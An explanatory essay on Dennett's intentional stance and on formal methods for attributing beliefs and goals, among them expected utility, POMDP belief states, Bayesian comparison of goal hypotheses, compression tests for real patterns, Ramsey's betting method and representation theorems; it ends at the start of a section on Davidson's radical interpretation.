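# Dennett's Intentional Stance and Formal Theories of Attributing Beliefs and Goals

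## What it means to attribute beliefs and goals, and the mathematics used

To attribute a belief to something is to say that it takes the world to be a certain way, and to attribute a goal or desire is to say that it wants things to turn out a certain way. People habitually attribute beliefs and goals to one another, to animals and to some machines, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this habit. On his view, a believer is any system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this method the intentional stance. Several formal theories also set conditions for attributing beliefs and goals, using decision theory, logic, Bayesian inference (reasoning from evidence by the rules of probability) and filtering (estimating something unseen from a series of noisy signals).

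Suppose a dog watches its owner put a bowl of food behind the kitchen door. Anyone who sees this will say that the dog thinks the food is behind the door, and will expect it to go there when it is hungry. If the owner moves the bowl while the dog sleeps, they will still expect the dog to go behind the door, because the prediction depends only on where the dog thinks the bowl is. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. An observer knows which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about maze experiments or the mouse's training.

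An observer cannot predict behaviour from a belief alone. A dog that thinks its food is in the kitchen will stay on its rug if it has just eaten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) makes the same point: a person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry. Observers therefore have to attribute beliefs and desires together, and can often change one and keep the same prediction by changing another. A dog that goes to the garden door may want food and think the bowl is outside, or it may know where the bowl is and want a run. Dennett accepted this circularity and thought it was no accident. He held that, for an unfamiliar creature, the only things an observer can hold fixed are its survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

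### Three separate questions

When we ask what a dog thinks and wants, we assume that it has beliefs and goals of some kind and ask which ones to attribute to it. Much of the formal work addresses this question. The observer lists possible combinations of beliefs and goals and looks for the one that best fits what the dog does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that a method for inferring goals from actions cannot determine whether to treat a thing as an agent, since it will return a best-fitting goal for anything it is run on. Their example is a falling stone. Newton's laws predict its parabolic path directly, whereas someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path.

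Settling both of those questions still leaves open what makes an attribution true. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described two opposing views. The first treats having a belief as like having a virus, a fact inside the person that observers guess at with more or less success. The second treats it as more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett rejected the choice between them and tried to keep something of each. The dispute continues under other names. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, contrast representationalists, who hold that a belief is a representation in the mind that helps to cause behaviour, with superficialists, who identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions. Superficialists compare believing to being extraverted, which does not require any single inner state.

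Someone can answer either of these questions without answering the other. They might rank the dog's possible goals precisely without having an opinion about what makes the top one its actual goal, or be quite sure that beliefs are inner representations without knowing which ones this dog has.

### Policies, utilities and hidden states

The formal theories share a few terms. One is *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of inputs and actions. The dog's policy covers what it does when it smells food in the kitchen, and also what it would do if it smelled food in the garden or heard the lead come off its hook, even if neither ever happens. A policy therefore contains far more than any observer sees, and the theories differ in how much of it they assume the observer knows. Orseau and colleagues work from a single record of inputs and outputs, whereas McGregor,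 timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, suppose the theorist knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would behave under any sequence of inputs.

A *utility function* is a numerical measure of how much an agent is taken to want each outcome. It need not track pleasure: as Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, notes, a person may rank an outcome highly because it is fair or honourable and be less happy when it comes about. Actions usually have uncertain results, so decision theorists use *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action:

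EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the dog assigns a utility of 10 to food, 4 to a run in the garden and 0 to an empty kitchen, and a probability of 0.7 to there being food in the kitchen. Going to the kitchen then has an expected utility of 7 and going to the garden has 4, so a dog that maximises expected utility goes to the kitchen. If it goes to the garden instead, its probability of food in the kitchen may have dropped below 0.4, or its utility for a run may have risen above 7. The circularity of belief and desire appears here too, because the choice alone does not determine which of them changed.

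A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model of decisions made over several steps, as most behaviour requires. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four things: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the expected reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In an MDP, the agent always knows exactly which state it is in.

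The dog cannot see through the door, so it does not know the state. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the state is hidden, and the agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. In place of the state, the agent can use a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each state the world might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares, numbered from west to east, with the goal at square three. The agent can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other squares look alike. Each attempt to move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent the opposite way. At either end of the row, a blocked move leaves it where it is. The agent starts with probability one third on each ordinary square. It tries to go east and does not find itself at the goal, so its probabilities for squares one, two and four become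 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second try with the same result, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Failing to see the goal is evidence about where the agent is, and here it makes the agent increasingly confident that it is in square four, beyond the goal.

In a POMDP, an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* presents an example with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. The agent can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If the agent starts undecided, one growl from the left raises its probability for "left" from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. Listening changes nothing behind the doors and incurs a penalty each time, so an observer who wants to explain why the agent listens has to mention what the agent does not yet know.

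An agent may also have the wrong model of its situation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes the agent's world-model, which describes how states produce observations and how actions change states, from the world itself, which may not obey that model. Without this distinction, theories of attribution could not allow for false beliefs, such as a dog's false belief about its bowl.

### Bayes' rule at a fork in the path

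The agent in a POMDP reasons from observations to a hidden state. Someone watching the agent can reason in the same way, with the agent's goal as the hidden thing. The tool in both cases is *Bayes' rule*, which fixes how much a piece of evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. P(E) is the same for any two hypotheses, so one can compare them without it by multiplying their prior odds by the ratio of their likelihoods.

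Suppose a creature comes to a fork ten times and takes the branch that leads to food on eight of those visits. Under one hypothesis, the creature wants food and takes that branch with probability 0.9 on each visit. Under the other, it turns at random and takes that branch with probability 0.5.

| | "It wants food" | "It turns at random" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each turn towards the food | 0.9 | 0.5 |
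| Probability of each turn away | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the whole record | 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0043 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |
| Posterior, from even prior odds | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Both likelihoods are tiny because any particular sequence of ten turns is improbable. Their ratio, about 4.4, determines how far the evidence shifts the odds. An observer who starts with even odds ends with odds of 4.4 to 1 that the creature wants food, a posterior probability of about 0.82. Ten more visits with the same record would raise it to about 0.95.

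The 0.82 depends on the prior. An observer who initially gave "it wants food" a probability of 0.1 would reach only about 0.33 on the same evidence. Rescorla gives a medical example with a similar result. If 2.5 per cent of people have a disease, and a test is wrong 5 per cent of the time for both ill and healthy people, a person who tests positive has only about a 33 per cent chance of being ill.

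The hypothesis also has to allow for mistakes. A hypothesis that the creature wants food and never errs would have a likelihood of zero after a single wrong turn, and no later evidence could raise it. Orseau and colleagues therefore model agents that take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, where ε is a small error rate. The fork hypothesis sets ε = 0.1, which fits a record of eight in ten rather well. An observer who did not know the rate in advance would have weaker evidence for the hypothesis. If they average over all values of ε between 0 and 1, as Orseau and colleagues do in their basic model, the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.1 and the posterior to 0.67.

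The comparison also covers only the hypotheses on the list. If the food was always on the left, "it tends to turn left" and "it wants food" could predict the same turns with the same probabilities. Bayes' rule would then leave the odds between them unchanged, and the observer would have to move the food to tell them apart.

Several of the later theories express such results as *code length*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the code length is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write down the data using a code built on that model. A model that predicts the data better gives a shorter code. Each turn takes one bit under "it turns at random", so the creature's record takes 10 bits. A turn towards the food takes 0.15 bits under "it wants food" and a turn away takes 3.32, so the same record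 takes 7.86 bits. The second code is 2.14 bits shorter, which is the base-2 logarithm of 4.4, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the record. Orseau and colleagues report natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, and the same difference is about 1.48 nats.

Code length makes it easy to penalize complicated hypotheses. One prior that Orseau and colleagues consider assigns a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to a hypothesis with an n-bit description, so each extra bit halves the prior. If "it wants food" took ten more bits to state than "it turns at random", the creature would have to keep up its record for about 47 visits before the two hypotheses became equally probable.

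The positions below use this mathematics in different ways, except for Dennett's, which doesn't use it. He holds that a system is a believer if its behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance. Decision theorists derive probabilities and utilities from a pattern of preferences, while researchers in a logical tradition look for definitions of belief that a system can satisfy. Researchers in inverse planning assume that an agent chose its actions by roughly rational planning, and infer the beliefs and desires behind them. Orseau and colleagues compare predictions to calculate how probable it is that a system is an agent rather than a "device", their word for a system described directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces this comparison with a test of whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its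 holding beliefs and acting optimally on them. McGregor and colleagues count an attribution as permissible whenever the system's policy is optimal for it, accept that many attributions will usually qualify, and regard agent and mechanism as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. Representationalists would object to most of this, since they hold that an attribution can fit everything a creature does and still misdescribe what is in its head.

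## Dennett's view: a believer is what the intentional stance predicts

Dennett's account began as a claim about method. In *Intentional Systems*, he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour someone can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought it misplaced to ask whether a chess computer really has beliefs, because its opponent will make the same predictions whether they talk about its beliefs or its stored information. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he made the much stronger claim that there is nothing more to being a believer than being predictable in this way, "reliably and voluminously". Such a system believes that it is raining, for example, if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. The essay became the second chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett discussed to what extent beliefs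 are real in *Real Patterns* (1991), and returned to the theory in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), a chapter for a handbook of the philosophy of mind.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

An opponent can predict what a chess computer will do next in three ways, which Dennett calls stances. From the *physical stance*, they work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the type hits the paper and prints a reply. Nobody would do this for a whole game, because there are too many variables. But the physical stance is the one people use to predict breakdowns, such as an unplugged computer printing nothing.

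From the *design stance*, the opponent ignores what the machine is made of and predicts its move from how it is supposed to work. If they know the program, they can work out the move by following its instructions. They can do this at the level of strategy generators, of multipliers and dividers, or of transistors, as long as each part does its job. People use this stance all the time without noticing. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but they need physics to predict what it will do when full of liquid helium.

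By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still ask what the best move would be, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and what the machine knows about the position, and expect the machine to play it. This is the *intentional stance*. It is the riskiest of the three stances because it assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough to find the rational move. The opponent often cannot name the exact move, but can rule out most legal moves in a typical position because there is no good reason to play them.

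Dennett regards the choice between stances as practical. The same person can, without contradiction, use the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing its hardware.

### What a system ought to believe and want

In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out the intentional strategy in steps. The predictor decides to treat a system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. They then predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

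Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a crowded room don't usually know the ratio of spectacles to trousers, although they could easily count, because they have no interest in it. But if a man watched a friend load a gun, hardly anyone will accept that he didn't know it was loaded. The rule yields only true beliefs, so each false belief needs its own explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that they are in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that they seem to see a snake on it.

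The predictor first attributes desires for survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be good for it or to be the best means to something else it wants. Speech allows much finer attributions, since no one could work out from silent behaviour that a person wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. Speech can also create precision. A customer who asks for baked beans has no number in mind, and would have to invent one if the waiter asked how many. Dennett suspects that beliefs look like sentences stored in the head largely because people so often have to put them into words.

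The predictor also starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers its estimate of the agent's rationality as it observes mistakes. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that this approach cannot account for the plainly irrational beliefs people hold.

A prediction made this way can be very safe but reveal almost nothing about the mechanism behind the behaviour. Dennett was ready to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five, because they know the answer and want to get it right. The same prediction would hold for Martian mathematicians, whatever they had in place of brains, so its success does not support any particular theory of how mathematicians calculate. Dennett concluded that intentional explanation cannot serve as a psychology, because it takes for granted the intelligence that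 a psychology has to explain. He explained that the strategy works on people because evolution designed them to believe and want what they ought to, but he considered this explanation true but uninformative.

### Lecterns, stones and thermostats

Beliefs and desires that fit an object's behaviour are easy to find. Dennett asked his audience to suppose that the lectern in front of them believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer, because treating it as one gives people no predictive power they did not already have. Everyone knew that it would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to match. The same goes for a stone lying on a path, which everyone already expects to stay there, and for the falling stone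 that Orseau and colleagues describe.

The strategy helps somewhat in many cases between the lectern and a person. An electrician explaining how to protect a water pump told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths. Gardeners do well to plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. Dennett declined to divide such cases into real believers and things that are handy to treat as believers, because he thought the task would never end, or would end only by decree.

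The thermostat is Dennett's main borderline case. Unlike the lectern, it does different things in different conditions. A person who knows nothing about its mechanism can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room at a certain temperature and turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An engineer doesn't need to suppose this. The supposed beliefs also have very little to be about. The same mechanism would regulate the water level if connected to a tank, or speed if connected to a train, so nothing in the mechanism itself makes its state a belief about heat.

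Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without its registering the change, so its internal states could be about fewer things. At the far end of this progression is a human being, who would change state on arriving anywhere but a nearly perfect copy of Earth. Dennett finds no point in the progression where real representation begins. He also uses it to answer the complaint that his criterion is shallow, since only a system with a very elaborate internal organization could behave in ways that call for attributing a rich and specific set of beliefs to it. Ned Block and John Searle deny that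 meeting such a criterion is enough.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, separates the cases more sharply with what he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. We are unlikely to find a physiological feature that all these episodes share and the rest of the animal's behaviour lacks, but a desire for food unifies them. Attributing a desire to a thermostat adds no such unity, because one simple mechanism already explains every occasion on which its switch closes.

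### What the Martians would miss

Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern creates a difficulty. If something is a believer because the stance yields predictions that people could not otherwise get, then an observer who could get them all from physics would have no reason to regard anything as a believer. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict human behaviour particle by particle, and to whom people were as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They could forecast the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without thinking about buyers or sellers. It would seem that people are believers only relative to observers with human limitations.

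Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the fingers and vocal cords. But a different person could have placed the order with different movements, and the market would have behaved the same way afterward. A Martian who does not see this has missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone could describe a spark plug atom by atom without realizing that other devices would do the same job in the same socket.

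He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the human knew nothing of this.

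Dennett had used a similar argument in 1971 against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to take four steps and press a bar with its nose for food, and then moves the bar an inch further away. If the training had established a law about bodily movements, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. People expect it to take a fifth step because they assume it wants the food.

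A Martian with unlimited computing power could answer some of this by running the physics for every way of placing the order and every position of the bar. Its predictions would all be correct, but it would have only an endless list of results and no description of what they had in common. Dennett's case therefore has to rest on that missing description, and he needed to explain what makes a pattern real even for observers who have no use for it.

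### Noisy bars and the compression test

Dennett illustrated that account with six pictures. He wrote a program that printed frames of ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white dots along each row, so that every frame had five black bars. The program also added random noise, at a different rate for most of the frames. The bars are almost perfect in frame D, where the rate was 1 per cent, but nothing remains of them in frame F, where it was 50 per cent, and a viewer cannot tell from frame F that the same program produced it.

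Someone can always send a friend one of these frames dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. For frame D, they can use far fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the few dots that do not fit. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random when no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Dennett turned this into a test for patterns, by which a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

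The code and the noise both affect how much shorter the description is. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so a plain list of exceptions soon gets long. A better code takes the noise rate into account. At 25 per cent noise, it uses about 0.4 bits for each dot that fits the bars and 2 bits for each one that does not. The table gives the approximate number of bits for each frame, excluding the short description of the bars.

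| Frame | Noise | Listing each exception | Code that uses the noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

Dennett illustrates the idea with a plain list, which saves space only for frame D. The bars in A, B, C and E still pass his test because a shorter description exists, even if it is not the first one that comes to mind. Describing F in terms of bars saves no space under either code. A pattern can also be real when nobody notices it. If someone rewrote frame B as a string of base-16 digits, hardly any reader would suspect that it contained bars.

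Dennett used John Conway's Game of Life to extend his argument from dots to beliefs. The game is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Anyone can use this rule to predict everything that happens on the grid, so a human observer is in the position of the Martians. Players nevertheless talk about "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel across the grid, and "eaters" that destroy them. One could in principle use such parts to build a general-purpose computer of about ten trillion cells and have it play chess. An observer who realized what it was doing could predict its behaviour by looking for White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program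 might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

Dennett also calls this saving compression, but it differs in kind from the saving in the frames. Treating the machine as a chess player reduces the amount of calculation but introduces some errors. It does not shorten the description of the grid, because the rule and the starting position already describe, briefly and exactly, everything that will ever happen there.

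### A mild realism

Instrumentalists hold that talk of beliefs is a useful tool for prediction but describes nothing real. Dennett's critics often placed him among them because his criterion refers only to predictive success. Dennett admitted that he had sometimes invited the reading that a thing could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, but he rejected it. People are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. In 1991 he made the same point against Richard Rorty, who thought that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett remarks that astrologers also see their elaborate system at work everywhere, but that people have got rich only by selling it to others, not by betting on it.

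Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic replied that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and another that they are real. Dennett thought it more helpful to ask which abstract objects are useful. He defined his own "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. This point is as exact as any centre of gravity, but it is useless. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help to represent real forces, and he thought beliefs deserve to be taken seriously for a similar reason.

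Jerry Fodor was a much stronger realist, who held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett separates the claim that there is a real pattern in behaviour, which people describe in terms of beliefs, from the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it. He considers the first beyond doubt. In 1981 he expected some loose version of the second to prove correct. By 1991 he had an alternative, shared with Paul Churchland, on which beliefs seem sharp and separate because people report them in separate words. To illustrate it, Dennett made more frames, this time starting from dots that clustered loosely around five positions. The program repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave them all the colour of the majority. Fairly crisp bars appeared, although the program had never printed any.

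Dennett also accepted that two different interpretations of a person might be equally good, with nothing further to decide between them. He called his position mild realism, but said the view itself was clearer than either the label "realism" or the label "instrumentalism". Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to and proposes a stricter test, on which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short computer program can translate the system's states into that pattern. A long list of special cases would make the program longer, so an interpretation that needed one would do badly on the test however well it predicted.

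### Whether the first believer needs an interpreter

If a believer is something that can be predicted by adopting a stance, it seems that somebody has to adopt that stance. That person must have beliefs about the system and want to predict it, so they must already be a believer. They would then need their own interpreter, who would need another, and so on without end.

Dennett blocks the regress by requiring only that the intentional stance would work if someone used it. A dog alone on an island is a believer if an observer could predict its behavior this way, even if no observer ever comes. Dennett also notices that his Martian treats the human as a rival in a contest, and so as a believer. He concludes that beings who observe, theorize and communicate must see themselves as intentional systems. The Martians might therefore fail to apply the concept of belief to humans, but they could not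 lack the concept.

This stops the chain of interpreters, but the definition of belief still refers to a strategy that only a believer could adopt. In 1971, Dennett had suggested how to handle such problems. A theorist who describes signals in the brain takes out "a loan of intelligence", because something has to understand the signals. To repay it, the theorist must replace whatever understands them with a mechanism. The interpreter could be replaced in the same way if a mechanism without beliefs can find patterns. Gładziejewski's *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (2025) offers a possible start by describing how people learn internal models of their surroundings by extracting real patterns from sensory data. Until someone fully replaces the interpreter with such a mechanism, Dennett has told us how to recognize believers but has not defined belief without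 relying on the concept of belief.

### Mölder's ascription theory

Mölder (2018), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, defends a form of interpretivism that relies less on prediction. He ties mental states to folk psychology, the everyday framework in which people make sense of one another, and argues that a belief has no nature beyond what that framework contains. He thinks beliefs are like dust, a comparison he borrows from Dennett: dust, unlike water, has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. A single kind of belief may turn out to involve several kinds of brain process, but this would not show that people had been wrong about what a belief is.

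Mölder treats the question of what it is to have a belief separately. A person has a belief when it is "canonically" ascribable to them, which means roughly that the standards of folk psychology support the ascription. Mölder argues against explaining these standards by what an ideal interpreter would say, so his theory requires neither an ideal observer nor an actual one. If it is true to say of Anna that she believes it is raining, then she has the property of believing that it is raining. Following the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, Mölder calls such properties pleonastic, meaning that they come with the true description and add nothing to the world's basic constituents. He therefore sees no need for a theory of how belief properties relate to physical ones. He denies that his view is instrumentalism or the fictionalist view that belief talk is a kind of make-believe.

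On this theory, neuroscience can change folk psychology, for instance by changing what people count as self-control, but it cannot overrule folk psychology from outside. Mölder takes an example from Scott Sehon, in which someone meets every ordinary condition for wanting to watch a baseball game, but a scientist announces that they do not want to because a hidden property is missing. Most people would think that the scientist had changed the subject. Mölder can say this because he relies on an existing practice, so he need not say how much predictive success a believer needs. But that practice developed around people and familiar animals, and it gives less guidance about unfamiliar systems.

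### How much gain, at what cost and for whom

Dennett has to say how much predictive success makes a system a believer, but he never puts a number on "reliably and voluminously". The predictive gain is often measurable. In a footnote, he estimates that the intentional stance can usually eliminate ninety per cent of the legal moves in chess. If all the legal moves were equally likely beforehand and the remaining ones are equally likely afterwards, this saves about 3.3 bits per move.

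Dennett discusses the effort of prediction at more length. In his example, Jones bets on the next dot in a series using a simple pattern with a high error rate, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown's predictions are better but take much more work, and Jones may earn just as much by placing more bets. Dennett thinks the right balance between accuracy and effort depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the predictor can spare, and that evolution and culture have mostly settled it for us. He doesn't specify how much extra effort a given reduction in errors is worth.

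The gain also depends on what the observer could already do. A child may gain a good deal from treating a thermostat as a believer, but an engineer gains nothing, and Nozick's Martians gain nothing from treating anyone as one. The compression test compares every description with the same dot-by-dot record, which seems to avoid this problem but sets a standard that is very easy to beat. A record of the lectern's position over a year would compress to almost nothing, so the lectern has a real pattern too. To exclude it, we have to compare the description in terms of beliefs and desires with the best description that does without them, and Dennett does not say how to find that description or how large the difference has to be.

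## Attribution by decision theory and by logical definition

Dennett attributes beliefs and desires together but doesn't quantify either. More than fifty years before *True Believers*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to measure both from a person's choices. In the 1970s, computer scientists began a separate tradition. They wanted to say what a machine believes, and looked for a definition that would distinguish good ascriptions from bad ones.

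### Ramsey's measurement of belief

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey asked what it means to believe something to a particular degree. He thought the degree of a belief was how far a person would act on it. He rejected the idea that firmer beliefs come with stronger feelings, because people feel practically nothing about things they take for granted. Actions also depend on desires, so he needed a way to separate the effects of belief and desire. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs his method step by step.

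Suppose that, of the prizes in a raffle, Ruth wants the piano most and the pencil least, and the weather doesn't affect how much she wants any of them. The observer first needs a proposition that Ruth thinks is as likely to be true as false. It must also be *ethically neutral*, Ramsey's term for a proposition whose truth does not matter to her in itself. The observer tries "this coin will land heads" and offers her two bets. The first pays the piano on heads and the pencil on tails, and the second pays the pencil on heads and the piano on tails. If Ruth doesn't mind which bet she gets, her *credence* (degree of belief) in heads must be 1/2. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first bet.

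The observer can now measure Ruth's desires. They give the piano a value of 1 and the pencil a value of 0, then look for a prize that Ruth ranks equally with a bet that pays the piano on heads and the pencil on tails. If this prize is the radio, it has a value of 1/2. They then look for a prize that she ranks equally with a bet that pays the radio on heads and the pencil on tails. If this prize is the teapot, it has a value of 1/4. They can continue halving the gaps until the scale is as fine as they need.

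Finally, the observer offers Ruth a bet that pays the piano if it rains tomorrow and the pencil if it does not. Suppose she is indifferent between this bet and the teapot. If c is her credence in rain, the bet is worth c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0, which must equal 1/4, so c is 1/4. More generally, if she is indifferent between a certain prize and a bet on a proposition P:

credence in P = (value of the certain prize − value of the prize if P is false) / (value of the prize if P is true − value of the prize if P is false)

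The choice of 0 and 1 doesn't affect Ruth's credence in rain. If the observer had given the pencil 20 and the piano 100, the radio would be worth 60 and the teapot 40, and her credence would be 20/80, which is still 1/4. Ramsey's values form an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*. The observer can therefore meaningfully say that the step from pencil to radio is twice the step from pencil to teapot, but not that Ruth wants the piano twice as much as the radio.

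The method assumes that Ruth values a bet at the average of its prizes, weighted by her credences. Ramsey admitted that this theory of action "cannot be made adequate to all the facts", but considered it a useful approximation. Bradley defends him by saying that nobody can measure anything without some theory of what they are measuring. The method also requires, for any two prizes, a third whose value is halfway between them. The value of the prizes must not depend on the proposition in question, so an umbrella would be a bad prize for a bet on rain. The method gives no result for the Zen monk imagined by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who has opinions about the weather but is indifferent among all outcomes.

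Ramsey's method avoids the circularity of belief and desire that Dennett accepted, because the right series of choices can separate a person's beliefs from their desires. But the method does not apply to most of the systems Dennett hoped to cover, because they cannot be offered conditional bets. A dog, for example, cannot be offered the piano if it rains. The observer must also already know that Ruth understands the bets the same way the observer does.

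### What the representation theorems assume and deliver

Ramsey sketched a proof that his method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions. Later theorists proved several *representation theorems* of this kind, each stating conditions under which someone's preferences match the ranking of options by expected utility, for some choice of probabilities and utilities. As McGregor and colleagues note, the theorems differ in the kind of options being compared. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries with known probabilities, so their theorem can be used to measure only desires.

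Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), defined acts as functions from states of the world to consequences. Taking an umbrella, for instance, leads to one consequence if it rains and another if it does not. Savage assumed that the agent can rank all such functions consistently, including absurd ones, such as an act that produces a sunny picnic in states where it pours all day. He also assumed the sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two acts depends only on the states in which their consequences differ. The agent must rank consequences in the same way whatever the state, and must be able to divide the possible states into ever less probable events. If the preferences meet these and some more technical conditions, exactly one probability function fits them, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

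Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided the absurd acts by using preferences among propositions, such as "it rains" and "it rains and I have an umbrella". In their theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. They assumed that the agent can rank a very large set of propositions, each of which can be divided without end into less probable ones. They also assumed that if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" never ranks above both A and B or below both.

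Their theorem allows a wider range of probabilities and values for the same preferences. Suppose a gardener gives rain a probability of 1/2, values rain at 1 and a dry day at −1, and so values the prospect of tomorrow at 0. Her preferences would also fit a probability of 3/4 for rain, with rain worth 2/3 and a dry day worth −2, which again average 0. The second set of numbers comes from multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 plus half its original value, and dividing that value by the same factor. This preserves all her preferences as long as she originally values every proposition at more than −2. The probabilities become unique only if her values have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

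All these theorems start from preferences, but an observer cannot infer an agent's preferences from its choices without already knowing what it believes. Ruth, for example, may take the teapot because she thinks the piano is a fake. McGregor and colleagues therefore start from behaviour, as Dennett's observer does.

### Davidson and Lewis on interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson ran experiments on decision-making with Patrick Suppes in the 1950s and later saw a problem like Ramsey's in language. Someone who holds a sentence true does so because of what it means and what they believe, so an observer who knows neither cannot work out one without the other. Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for understanding a speaker without prior knowledge of their language or attitudes. He proposed that the interpreter assume the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, which he called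 the principle of charity. If a stranger agrees with "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and not otherwise, the interpreter can take the sentence to mean that it is raining.

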